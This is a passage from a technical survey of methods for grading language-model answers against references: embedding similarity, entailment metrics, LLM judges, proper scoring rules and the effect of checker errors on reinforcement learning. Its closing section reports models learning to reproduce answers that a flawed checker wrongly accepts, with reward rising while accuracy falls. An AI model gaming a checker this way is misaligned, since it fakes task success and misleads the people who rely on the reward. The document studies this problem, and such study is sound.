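KLE beat semantic entropy at every length, but its advantage over the best low-compute method was at most 0.02. Grouping by meaning adds little when answers are short. On multiple-choice questions, the ten samples fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, so semantic entropy was often close to zero whether the answer was right or wrong. Long answers vary more in wording, and there token entropy lost most of its usefulness while the methods based on meaning remained useful.

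The result for sentences is less certain because it comes from one set of 200 questions. For long answers, the results depended on model size. Among models with 26 to 72 billion parameters, P(true) reached 0.76 and KLE only 0.72, so asking a large model whether its own answer was true worked better than sampling ten more answers.

None of the methods came close to a perfect ranking. With errors limited to 20% of the questions answered, KLE allowed the models to answer 46% of questions on average. A perfect ranking would allow about 76%, given the models' average accuracy of 61%.

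## Comparing an answer's meaning with a reference

A grader that has a reference answer can compare it with the model's answer and accept the model's answer if the two mean the same thing. This doesn't require the answer's probability, so it works for text from any source, including models whose probabilities aren't available. However, its accuracy depends on how well the grader compares meanings.

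### Similarity and equivalence

Many tools for comparing texts measure similarity, which is a matter of degree and includes sharing a topic, but whether an answer is correct depends on whether it means the same thing as the reference. If the reference is "Unemployment fell in May", the answer "Unemployment rose in May" is wrong, even though the two sentences are very similar because both report a change in the same statistic in the same month.

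Sentences that people rate as highly similar often aren't equivalent. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, took 338 sentence pairs that earlier raters had scored between 4 and 5 on a scale where 5 means complete equivalence. Two annotators found that only 109 of them (32%) were paraphrases. Counting the 13 unresolved cases as paraphrases, rather than as non-paraphrases, would raise the share only to 36%.

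Some invented cases show what a grader has to handle. The question is which of two firms bought the other and for how much, and the reference answer is "Acme bought Birch for $40 million".

| Case | Answer | Accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Acme acquired Birch for $40 million" | Yes |
| Passive voice | "Birch was bought by Acme for $40 million" | Yes |
| Negation | "Acme did not buy Birch for $40 million" | No |
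| Antonym | "Acme sold Birch for $40 million" | No |
| Changed number | "Acme bought Birch for $14 million" | No |
| Swapped names | "Birch bought Acme for $40 million" | No |
| Added false detail | "Acme, a Danish firm, bought Birch for $40 million" (Acme is Swedish) | No |

The last verdict is debatable, because the answer is correct on everything the question asks. But it fails under Bulian and colleagues' definition, which rules out misleading additions.

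### Comparing embeddings

A grader can compare the embedding of an answer with that of the reference. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v, treated as vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that what counts as similar depends entirely on the embedding model's training. A model trained to find documents about company takeovers, for example, may not learn to separate "bought" from "sold".

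BERTScore and MoverScore compare individual tokens, giving each token an embedding that depends on the sentence around it. BERTScore matches every token with the most similar token in the other text:

Recall = average over reference tokens r of max cos(r, a), over all answer tokens a

Precision = average over answer tokens a of max cos(a, r), over all reference tokens r

The final score is usually F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. MoverScore instead computes the smallest total distance needed to move one text's token embeddings onto the other's, and can match one token with several.

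Averaging over tokens causes the same problem here as with token probabilities. Suppose identical words have a similarity of 1, synonyms 0.85, and "fell" and "rose" 0.80, because opposites tend to appear in the same contexts. If the reference is "Unemployment fell in May", the paraphrase "Joblessness declined in May" scores (0.85 + 0.85 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.925, and the error "Unemployment rose in May" scores (1 + 0.80 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.95. If synonyms have a similarity of s, the paraphrase scores higher only if "fell" and "rose" have a similarity below 2s − 1, which is 0.70 here.

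Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning on the Manifold* that strict likelihood depends too rigidly on exact wording to distinguish paraphrases from logical errors. They study diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens in any order. To check an answer, their method masks part of it, has the model fill the gaps, and measures how closely the result matches the original. To address the problem with likelihood, the measure includes cosine similarity between embeddings, which gives the model credit for restoring a paraphrase.

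They justify this by assuming that a text's log-likelihood changes by at most K times the distance its embedding moves. For texts a and b at a distance of ε, this gives

e^(−Kε) ≤ P(b) / P(a) ≤ e^(Kε)

This is a strong assumption. In the example from Janeiro and colleagues, "Streak test" was nearly 90 million times as likely as a description of the same test, so K would have to be very large or the two embeddings far apart. The bound also applies to errors. If the embeddings of "Unemployment fell in May" and "Unemployment rose in May" are close together, the bound implies that their likelihoods are similar too, which doesn't help tell them apart.

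### Shared words against shared meaning

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, measured how much embedding metrics depend on shared words. They regressed each metric's scores on four kinds of similarity between sentences: meaning (as rated by people), syntax, word forms and shared words. On machine translations, BERTScore had a weight of 0.27 for meaning and 0.61 for shared words. MoverScore's weights were almost the same, at 0.28 and 0.64. Sentence-BERT, which gives each sentence a single embedding, had weights of 0.37 for meaning and 0.22 for shared words.

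They then tested the metrics on 1,452 news sentences. Each was paired with a paraphrase from Freitag and colleagues that shared few of its words, and with a false copy in which a program had shuffled the nouns. The false copies clearly scored better than the paraphrases. However, many of the false copies were nonsense of a kind seldom seen in wrong answers, such as "Shark injures 13-year-old on dive lobster in California".

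A second test used 100 sentences from PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. One pair differs in whether Quintiq bought Dassault Systèmes or Dassault Systèmes bought Quintiq. The metrics slightly favoured the paraphrases, and BERTScore and MoverScore did worse than the sentence embeddings. But this test was easier, because the paraphrases also shared most of their words with the original.

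Newer embedding models still have this weakness. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite people's opinions, once with the same vocabulary but the opposite stance, and once with the same stance but different vocabulary. The second version should have the higher cosine similarity to the original. Over 875 opinions, it did so 48.3% of the time with sentence-T5-XL, 26.7% with e5-large-v2, 8.2% with all-mpnet-base and 6.3% with BGE-large, while guessing would give 50%. *Sentence Smith* (2025) calls this kind of measure triplet accuracy and applies it to controlled edits that change a sentence's meaning but little of its structure.

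These tests are deliberately hard, so they don't show how often embeddings would misjudge ordinary answers. But other evidence suggests the problem is widespread. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar failures in embeddings from both pretrained and instruction-tuned language models. In *PTEB* (2025), rewording the texts in 20 standard test sets lowered embedding models' average score on 18 of them.

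### A cosine similarity of 99%

A study from February 2026 seems to show the opposite, that embeddings recognise paraphrases very well. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, gave four models with 7 to 20 billion parameters 15,000 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. For each question, Llama 3.1 8B summarised people's replies to make the reference. After removing refusals, the researchers compared 11,515 answers per model with these references:

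| Measure | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 99.10–99.51% |
| BERTScore F1 | 83.3–84.8% |
| MoverScore | 50.9–53.4% |
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 9.1–20.0% |
| BLEU-1 (shared words) | 0.57–7.58% |
| Answers classified as entailment | 3.4–9.0% |

Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models preserve the meaning of the references but use almost entirely different words. They call this paraphrase at scale.

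A simpler explanation is that this cosine similarity is high for almost any two pieces of English text. The study averaged the token embeddings of RoBERTa-large, a model trained to predict masked words, not to separate sentences by meaning. If all its embeddings share a large common component, the differences between texts hardly change the angle between their vectors, and so hardly change the cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) have opposite second coordinates, but their cosine similarity is 0.995.

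The researchers could have settled this by also comparing each answer with the reference for a different question, but they report no such control. If those mismatched pairs also scored around 99%, we could conclude nothing about paraphrase from the original result.

Their examples support the simpler explanation. One question is about the strangest unsolved mystery. The reference includes the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, among others. Gemma 2 9B answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which isn't in the reference, and scored 99.52%. The answer is reasonable but doesn't paraphrase the reference, yet its score is higher than any model's average. In another example, a bare list of words such as "hello", "thanks" and "deadline" scored 97.95% against a sentence describing people's replies about workplace vocabulary.

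The entailment results also suggest that paraphrase was not widespread, since a paraphrase should follow from the original. This evidence is weak because many references describe a discussion ("Replies highlighted varied preferences") and don't answer the question. The BLEU figures are also hard to interpret. BLEU penalises answers shorter than the reference, and the prompt asked for fewer than 50 words, which may be why ROUGE-1 scores showed considerably more shared vocabulary. Without the control, the 99% figure is not evidence that the answers were correct or even equivalent to the references.

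### Entailment in both directions

Entailment models are better suited to grading because they have a category for contradiction. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, built a metric on them called Context-Aware Precision (CAP). A small language model first combines the question with each answer to form a full statement, so that "Acme" becomes "Acme bought Birch". An entailment model then compares the reference statement g with the predicted statement p in both directions. For each direction,

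D(g → p) = P(entailment) + 0.3 × P(neutral)

and the final score is

CAP = 0.85 × D(g → p) + 0.15 × D(p → g)

To test it, Yotkova and colleagues sorted answers into eight classes. The table lists them from best to worst, although the first three count as equally good and the last two may tie. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are averages over answers that people had classified.

| Class | Description | Average CAP |
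|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the reference | 98.6 |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | 86.8 |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also correct | 31.7 |
| Overinclusive-valid | Correct, with true additions | 49.9 |
| Partial | Only part of the required information | 78.0 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct, with false additions | 38.5 |
| Invalid | Wrong | 14.6 |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question's premise | 4.2 |

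CAP scores paraphrases far above wrong answers, which neither strict likelihood nor embeddings did reliably. The middle of the table is out of order because the formula gives a weight of 0.85 to whether the reference entails the answer, and only 0.15 to whether the answer entails the reference. Suppose the reference says that a bridge opened "on 3 May" and the answer says "in May". The reference entails the answer, so the first direction scores 1. The second direction is neutral and scores 0.3, so CAP is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895. If the answer instead gives the full date and adds that it was raining, the reference doesn't entail the answer, and CAP is only 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.405.

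These weights conflict with the definition of Bulian and colleagues, which requires an answer to contain at least the information in the reference. The direction from answer to reference tests that condition, but it gets only 15% of the weight. On the tuning data, the unequal weights raised the rank correlation between CAP and the order of the classes only slightly, from 0.580 with equal weights to 0.594.

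Entailment also can't show whether an addition is true if the reference doesn't mention it. If it was sunny when the bridge opened, "it was raining" is false, but its relation to the reference is still neutral and the score is 0.405. CAP still ranked true additions above false ones in 69.5% of pairs, perhaps because some false additions contradicted the reference or facts the entailment model had learned. BERTScore did so in only 30.9%.

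The full dataset has about 8,800 answers to school and university questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was prompted to write most of them, one class at a time, and people relabelled 1,638. On the test questions, CAP's rank correlation with the order of the classes was 0.60, compared with 0.27 for COMET (a metric trained on human ratings of translations), 0.16 for BERTScore and 0.11 for BLEU. Yotkova and colleagues didn't compare CAP with an LLM judge.

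CAP has a bigger problem with answers from real models. When GPT-4o answered about 1,000 of the questions, people classified 235 answers as alternative-correct. These had an average CAP score of 31.6, barely above the 25.7 for invalid answers. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, alternative-correct answers scored lower than invalid ones, at 26.8 against 38.8. Entailment can't show that "Mars" is a correct answer to "Name a planet" if the reference is "Venus", because neither statement follows from the other.

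### Using likelihood to score a verdict

A language model can also compare two texts if it gets a question about them. *ParaPLUIE*, a metric that Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, puts two sentences into a prompt that asks whether they mean the same thing. It then compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

Score = log [P("yes" | prompt) / P("no" | prompt)]

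A positive score means that "yes" is more probable than "no". This still uses likelihood, but the scored words are always "yes" and "no", and the answer being tested appears only in the prompt. An improbable word in that answer, such as "joblessness", therefore lowers the score only if it makes "yes" less probable relative to "no".

Lemesle and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and tested several prompts. The table gives the accuracy of the prompt that includes a few solved examples, with a threshold of zero. For BERTScore, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on each dataset, which favors BERTScore.

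| Dataset | Share of paraphrases | BERTScore | ParaPLUIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (news sentences) | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| PAWS (swapped words) | 44% | 64% | 75% |
| MCPG (older paraphrasing software) | 69% | 84% | 90% |
| Paraphrases by language models | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| Handmade difficult pairs | 50% | 57% | 86% |
| Balanced mixture of all five | 50% | 64% | 77% |

The difference is clearest on the handmade pairs. They include "He can't take the joke" and "He can't take the joker", which differ by one letter, and two ways of asking what pregnancy is like, one using the phrase "a bun in the oven". BERTScore did only slightly better than guessing on these pairs. Its scores also correlated strongly with the number of characters that differ between two sentences (between −0.55 and −0.86, depending on the dataset and the type of pair). For ParaPLUIE, when the prompt included examples, the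 correlations were between −0.25 and 0.

Swapped names were much harder. Without examples in the prompt, ParaPLUIE accepted about three-quarters of the PAWS pairs that were not paraphrases. These non-paraphrases had an average score of 12.8, which corresponds to "yes" being about 360,000 times as likely as "no", so a large score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. With examples, the average fell to −3.8, but ParaPLUIE still accepted about 35% of the non-paraphrases.

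ParaPLUIE compares two sentences without a question, although equivalence can depend on the question. In *\*-PLUIE*, Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the prompt for each task, so the prompt can include such context. They tested this approach on three tasks, using Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Llama 3 70B.

The first was a set of French sentence pairs in which people had replaced words with synonyms or with paronyms, words that look or sound alike but differ in meaning. With Phi-4 and a threshold of zero, the French prompt was 74% accurate. BERTScore, BLEU and the other similarity metrics got 33%, but this figure is misleading because the researchers had set those metrics' thresholds to maximise F1, which ignores correct rejections, so the metrics accepted every pair. Only 34% of the pairs were paraphrases, so rejecting every pair would have been about 66% accurate, 8 points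 below the new metric.

The second task was to judge translations into a formal language for network rules. Phi-4 with the adapted prompt was 81% accurate, compared with 67% for BERTScore. The third task was to choose the better of two revisions of a scientific paragraph. The metric's choices matched people's 61% of the time, compared with 45% for BERTScore.

Reading a verdict from a model's probabilities was seldom much more accurate than having the same model write it out. Phi-4 scored 74% and 81% on the first two tasks when it answered "yes" or "no". On the revisions, it agreed with people 53% of the time when it wrote out its choice. The clearer benefits of using probabilities are a graded score and speed. Because the model doesn't have to generate any text, Phi-4 took 3.6 minutes on the French pairs instead of 23.

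### Matching answers to a reference

Chatbots have made a simpler procedure practical, in which a grading model gets the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer matches the reference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from asking an LLM judge whether an answer is correct without giving it the reference. Such a judge must be able to solve the problem itself, whereas a matcher often only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit.

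They measured agreement with the correct verdicts by Scott's π, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders chose verdicts at random, using their average rate for each verdict. If both mark half the answers correct, Pₑ is 0.5, so a π of 0.97 means they agree on 98.5% of answers, and a π of 0.07 means they agree on 53.5%.

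The first test used answers by Qwen2.5-7B to difficult mathematics problems, where a rule-based program could supply the correct verdicts:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, given the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, given the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
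| Choosing the most likely option | 0.07 |

A model with 1.7 billion parameters that had the reference graded far better than a model with 671 billion that didn't. The last row shows the standard likelihood method for multiple-choice tests, whose results were almost unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this method does badly because the model can't reason before its score is computed. Wording is unlikely to be the main reason, because the options are mostly numbers and formulas.

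Human graders marked about 800 ordinary-language responses on each of two exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent models given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. When the strongest models graded without the reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct.

These results apply only to questions with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or had several correct answers, leaving 493 of about 800 from MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 from GPQA-Diamond. That filtering excludes the alternative correct answers on which CAP did badly, so the two studies don't show which method is better. For a task such as "give a graph that contains a cycle", Chandak and colleagues note that checking the answer directly would be easier than comparing it with a reference, since countless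 graphs are correct.

The wording of the prompt affects how strict the grader is. Michail and colleagues gave a small Llama 3 model pairs of sentences and changed only the phrase describing what to look for. When the model was told to look for "paraphrases", it accepted 9.3% of non-paraphrases and rejected 11.8% of true ones, averaged over several datasets. When it was told to look for "semantically equivalent" sentences, these figures were 1.2% and 41.0%.

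### The hard cases side by side

No study has tested every method on all seven cases from the start of this section. In the table, M marks a result measured on similar cases, and R marks one inferred only from how the method works.

| Case | Accept? | Embedding similarity | Two-way entailment | Language model with the reference text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Yes | Can fall below an error with shared words (M) | High (M) | Accepted about half in French (M) |
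| Passive voice | Yes | High, but so are swapped names (R) | High (R) | Accepts (R) |
| Negation | No | High (R) | Low (R) | Rejects (R) |
| Antonym | No | Often above a paraphrase (M) | Low (R) | Rejects (R) |
| Changed number | No | High (R) | Low (R) | Rejects in mathematics (M) |
| Swapped names | No | Often high (M) | Low (R) | Small models often accept (M) |
| Added false detail | No | Often above a true addition (M) | Middling (M) | Depends on the prompt (R) |

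The French result for synonyms comes from the test of \*-PLUIE, in which Phi-4 accepted only 54% of the true paraphrases. Phi-4 wasn't given a question to show which differences mattered, so this result may underestimate how well it would grade answers. Contradictory and invalid answers had low average CAP scores, which supports the entailment column for negations, antonyms and changed numbers, but Yotkova and colleagues didn't report these errors separately.

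Special training helps a classifier handle swapped names, but the classifier can still do badly on other pairs. Michail and colleagues trained a small classifier on PAWS, and its error rate on a multilingual version of that dataset was 15.2%, compared with 33% to 45% for Llama 3. On the 338 highly similar pairs, the trained classifier was wrong 54.1% of the time, while rejecting every pair would have produced an error rate of 32%.

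Whether a grading model marks a changed number as wrong depends on the tolerance in its prompt. Chandak and colleagues allow numeric answers to differ from the reference by less than 1%, which makes sense for calculations with rounding. Applied to dates, the same rule would accept a wrong year, since 2013 differs from 2014 by only 0.05%. A capable model would probably notice the error, but the prompt makes no exception for dates.

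Prompts also differ on added details. Chandak and colleagues' prompt lets an answer contain more information than the reference and tells the grader not to assess whether the answer is correct, so an answer that falsely calls Acme a Danish firm would probably pass. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) allows extra details that don't change or contradict the answer. The false nationality would probably pass here too, because it doesn't affect who bought whom.

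*WinSyn* (2026) uses a prompt that could catch it. The grader splits the answer into separate assertions, marks each as correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and computes

Score = 1 − (incorrect assertions / all assertions)

If the grader has information that Acme is Swedish, it can mark the nationality as incorrect. If it lacks that information and the reference doesn't mention it, the claim counts as unverifiable and isn't penalized. The formula also lets correct facts offset an error. "Birch bought Acme" alone scores 0, but adding three correct facts about the two firms raises the score to 0.75, although the answer to the question is still wrong.

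## What tolerance for synonyms gains and loses

A more tolerant grader is more likely to accept "Joblessness declined in May", but it may also accept "Unemployment rose in May". Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often each happens and what people use the score for.

### Looser criteria and better ones

When a grader's threshold is lowered, it accepts more answers and still accepts all the ones it did before, so false rejections can only fall and false acceptances can only rise. A fall in false rejections is therefore no evidence that the grader has improved, because accepting rejected answers at random would also produce one. For example, if a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, accepting half of its rejects at random would cut false rejections to 5% of correct answers and raise false acceptances to 50% of wrong ones.

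Both rates can fall only if the grader gets better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the earlier token-embedding example, the paraphrase scored 0.925 and the error 0.95, so no threshold accepts the paraphrase and rejects the error. Claim-Conditioned Probability gave them 0.70 and 0.30, so any threshold between those scores separates them.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured both errors on 384 short answers to trivia and search questions, which people had labelled after looking up the facts. For graders that only accept or reject, the columns show false acceptance and false rejection. For other graders, they show the average credit given to wrong answers and withheld from correct ones.

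| Grader | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Reference appears somewhere in the answer | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| Classifier trained by Bulian and colleagues | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| LLM judge with the references, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm, their own method | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Going from exact match to the second row is a good trade, since it lowers false rejection by 54 points and raises false acceptance by only 5. The LLM judge makes fewer errors of both kinds than the second row, so it is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The classifier rejects slightly fewer correct answers than the judge but accepts wrong ones almost fifteen times as often.

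FactForm counts an answer as correct if it matches the reference, and otherwise checks it against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. Part of its advantage over the yes-or-no judge comes from being more lenient towards wrong answers, but it also ranks answers better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.985 against 0.894. Much of the gain has little to do with synonyms. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that the dataset marks incorrect are factually correct. They are often marked incorrect because the reference list is incomplete or out of date. A method that only tolerates paraphrases would still reject a correct answer that differs in meaning from every reference.

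### Error rates and what they do to a result

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors by the automatic checkers used in training. One of these studies, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues), gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3. The survey reports that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

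Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct:

| | Rule checker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 538 | 503 |
| Correct answers rejected | 62 | 97 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 134 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 400 | 266 |
| Reported accuracy | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 0% | 21% |

The judge's total is closer to the true 60%, even though it gives 232 wrong verdicts and the rule checker only 62. Its two kinds of error partly cancel in the total. For another model they might not. If a is the true accuracy and the error rates stay the same,

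Reported accuracy = FA + (1 − FA − FR) × a

where FA is the false acceptance rate and FR the false rejection rate. With this judge, a model that is right 30% of the time would appear to score 48.7%, and one that is right 90% of the time would appear to score 78.8%. Half of the difference between them disappears.

This judge was worse than the rule checker on both counts, so replacing the rules with it would gain nothing. But it doesn't represent all judges. Chandak and colleagues found near-perfect agreement on mathematics using a much smaller model that had the reference.

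Rule checkers do much worse outside mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on general questions about science and other subjects such as finance. Almost everything the checkers accepted was correct, but their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was only 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, compared with 0.78 to 0.95 on mathematics. At those recall rates, a model that was right 60% of the time on the general questions would score only about 21% to 35%.

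Both errors are usually less common when LLM judges grade prose. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and two of the researchers checked them. Based on their counts, the judge rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. Some of the correct answers it rejected agreed with the reference but were less specific. In *Inside-Out* (2025), exact match accepted 669 answers to one type of factual question, and an LLM judge accepted another 2,887. People checked 135 of the additional answers and found 129 correct.

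Judges differ in whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports hand checks of 100 verdicts per judge on mathematics problems. Gemma 2 27B had a false acceptance rate of 15% and no false rejections, while GPT-4o had no false acceptances and a false rejection rate of 10%. All these errors involved units. On HotPotQA, a set of questions with short factual answers, Gemma's false acceptance rate was 4% and its false rejection rate was 1%.

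### Honest probabilities

Strict likelihood can reward a model for honest probabilities, an advantage that most of the remedies lose. A scoring rule S(p, i) scores a forecast p after outcome i occurs. If the outcomes have probabilities q, the forecast's expected score is Σ qᵢ S(p, i). The rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than q, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one.

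The logarithmic score, log pᵢ, is strictly proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) points out that it is the negative of the loss used to train language models. The log-likelihood of a reference is this score, with strings as the outcomes. The proof uses the fact that log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. If every outcome is possible,

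Σ qᵢ log pᵢ − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ = Σ qᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = 1 − 1 = 0

so any forecast other than q loses on average. The logarithm is essential here. Suppose the right word is "fell" 70% of the time and "rose" 30% of the time:

| Probability given to "fell" | Expected logarithmic score | Expected score if the score is the plain probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.61 | 0.58 |
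| 0.9 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | 0.70 |

Using the plain probability as a score rewards a model for claiming to be certain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that, apart from rescaling, the logarithm is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. RLPR's average of token probabilities isn't proper, since for a one-token answer it is the plain probability.

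Dividing each answer's log-likelihood by its length also breaks the property. Suppose a one-token answer and a three-token answer are equally likely to be the reference. The best forecast under the divided score is 0.75 for the short answer and 0.25 for the long one. PMI fails because a model can raise its score by giving the answer a lower baseline.

A score can tolerate synonyms and still reward honest probabilities. One way is to add up the probabilities of all wordings that share a meaning and take the logarithm of the total. This is the logarithmic score with meanings, rather than strings, as the outcomes. It rewards honest probabilities for the meanings "fell" and "rose", however the model divides them among wordings. This works only if every string belongs to exactly one meaning class and the total includes every wording in the class.

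A proper score also needs a known outcome. When a chatbot reports its confidence in its own answer, someone has to decide whether the answer was correct, and the grader's mistakes affect the score. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, but exact match rejects 42% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. The answer has a 46% chance of being marked correct, so under a proper score based on these marks, the chatbot gets the best expected score by reporting a confidence of 0.46.

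Feng and colleagues observed this effect in a pilot study of 141 answers, where exact match rejected 42% of the correct ones. They used exact-match labels to choose among ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence, and measured the results by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness. By exact-match labels, the chosen adjustments improved the score by 0.239 over the unadjusted confidence, but by human labels they worsened it by 0.103. A system that withheld answers below a confidence of 0.8 would have given 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and only 8 fewer wrong ones. On new questions, the Brier score worsened by only 0.017, which could have been due to chance.

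### Repeatability, cost and second models

The other advantages of strict likelihood are that it is repeatable, takes little compute and needs no second model. The table shows which advantages each kind of remedy keeps.

| Remedy | Rewards honest probabilities? | Same result every time? | Extra work per answer | Second model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting for length or common wording | No | Yes | None or one run | No |
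| Scoring several wordings | Only the sum over complete lists | Yes, with fixed lists | One run per wording | To write the wordings |
| Averaging or weighting tokens | No | Yes | None or little | For weighting |
| Grouping sampled answers | Roughly, through the groups' shares | No | About ten more answers | Usually |
| Embeddings or entailment | No | Yes | One or two runs of a smaller model | Yes |
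| LLM judge | No | Not always | One or more runs of a large model | Yes |

A good LLM judge's scores vary fairly little from run to run. In the study by Feng and colleagues, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 differed by an average of 0.016 to 0.021 between two runs. The wording of the prompt may be a bigger problem. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that verdicts were not very consistent when judging prompts were reworded without changing the task. Using a judge can therefore remove the effect of the answer's wording but make the result depend on the prompt's wording. Companies can also change a hosted model without notice, so researchers may be unable to reproduce old results.

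Feng and colleagues paid about $0.0008 per answer for judging with references and about $0.0034 for FactForm, which includes a retrieval step. This is cheap for a test, but grading a million answers would cost about $800 or $3,400. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared LLMs with embedding models on 37 tasks, including paraphrase detection. The best LLM scored 77.6 overall and cost $154, while the best embedding model scored 77.2 and cost $0.11. Those tasks include few of the minimal errors that embeddings handle badly, so the similar scores don't show that embeddings are equally good graders.

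### When a model trains against the score

When a checker accepts a wrong answer in a test, the number of answers marked correct is too high by one. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake rewards the model for the wrong answer and makes it more likely to produce similar ones. A checker that rarely accepts wrong answers at the start of training can therefore accept many of them by the end.

Random errors are less dangerous. Gupta and Joshi show that if errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, comparing attempts at the same question leaves a learning signal proportional to

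J = 1 − FA − FR

For the MATH-500 checkers, J is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge, so both would still push the model towards correct answers if their errors were random. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues predict that models learn when J is positive, make no progress when it is zero and collapse when it is negative, and their coding experiments agreed. At a J of 0.3, false acceptances did slightly more harm than false rejections. Models scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. More computation may not make up such losses. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small models trained with artificial errors stayed behind even when they made many more attempts per question.

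Real checkers tend to repeat their mistakes on similar answers, so a model can learn from those mistakes. If a checker wrongly accepts an answer to a question that the model can't solve, and similar answers pass on other questions, producing them may be easier than solving the problems. Repeated false rejections have a milder effect, because they push the model towards correct answers in wordings that the checker accepts.

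However, false rejection slows learning. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a rule-based checker and reached an average accuracy of 55.0%. When they added a small language model to re-examine the answers the rules had rejected, accuracy rose to 57.3%.

They then trained that small model to check answers. Its recall on the rejected answers rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Although it was a better checker by both measures, it worked less well as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers, as judged independently by GPT-4o, fell. Accuracy peaked at 55.6% during this training. On general science, the model scored 35.9% after training with this checker, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% after training with the rule checker.

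Not every false acceptance does such damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models to write code using tests that wrongly passed some programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. They also cite an experiment in which researchers planted a false acceptance that the model could learn to trigger, and accuracy fell from a normal 85.6% to 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the rate of false acceptance matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the answers that the checker wrongly accepts.

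This is a reason to keep a strict reward even if it rejects many paraphrases. Gupta and Joshi say VeriFree's likelihood reward replaces a judge's false acceptances with the false rejections of exact match. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) focuses on another asymmetry, in which a checker's rejections can be far more reliable than its acceptances. When an LLM checked its own answers to olympiad problems, nearly all the answers it rejected were wrong, but it rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers.

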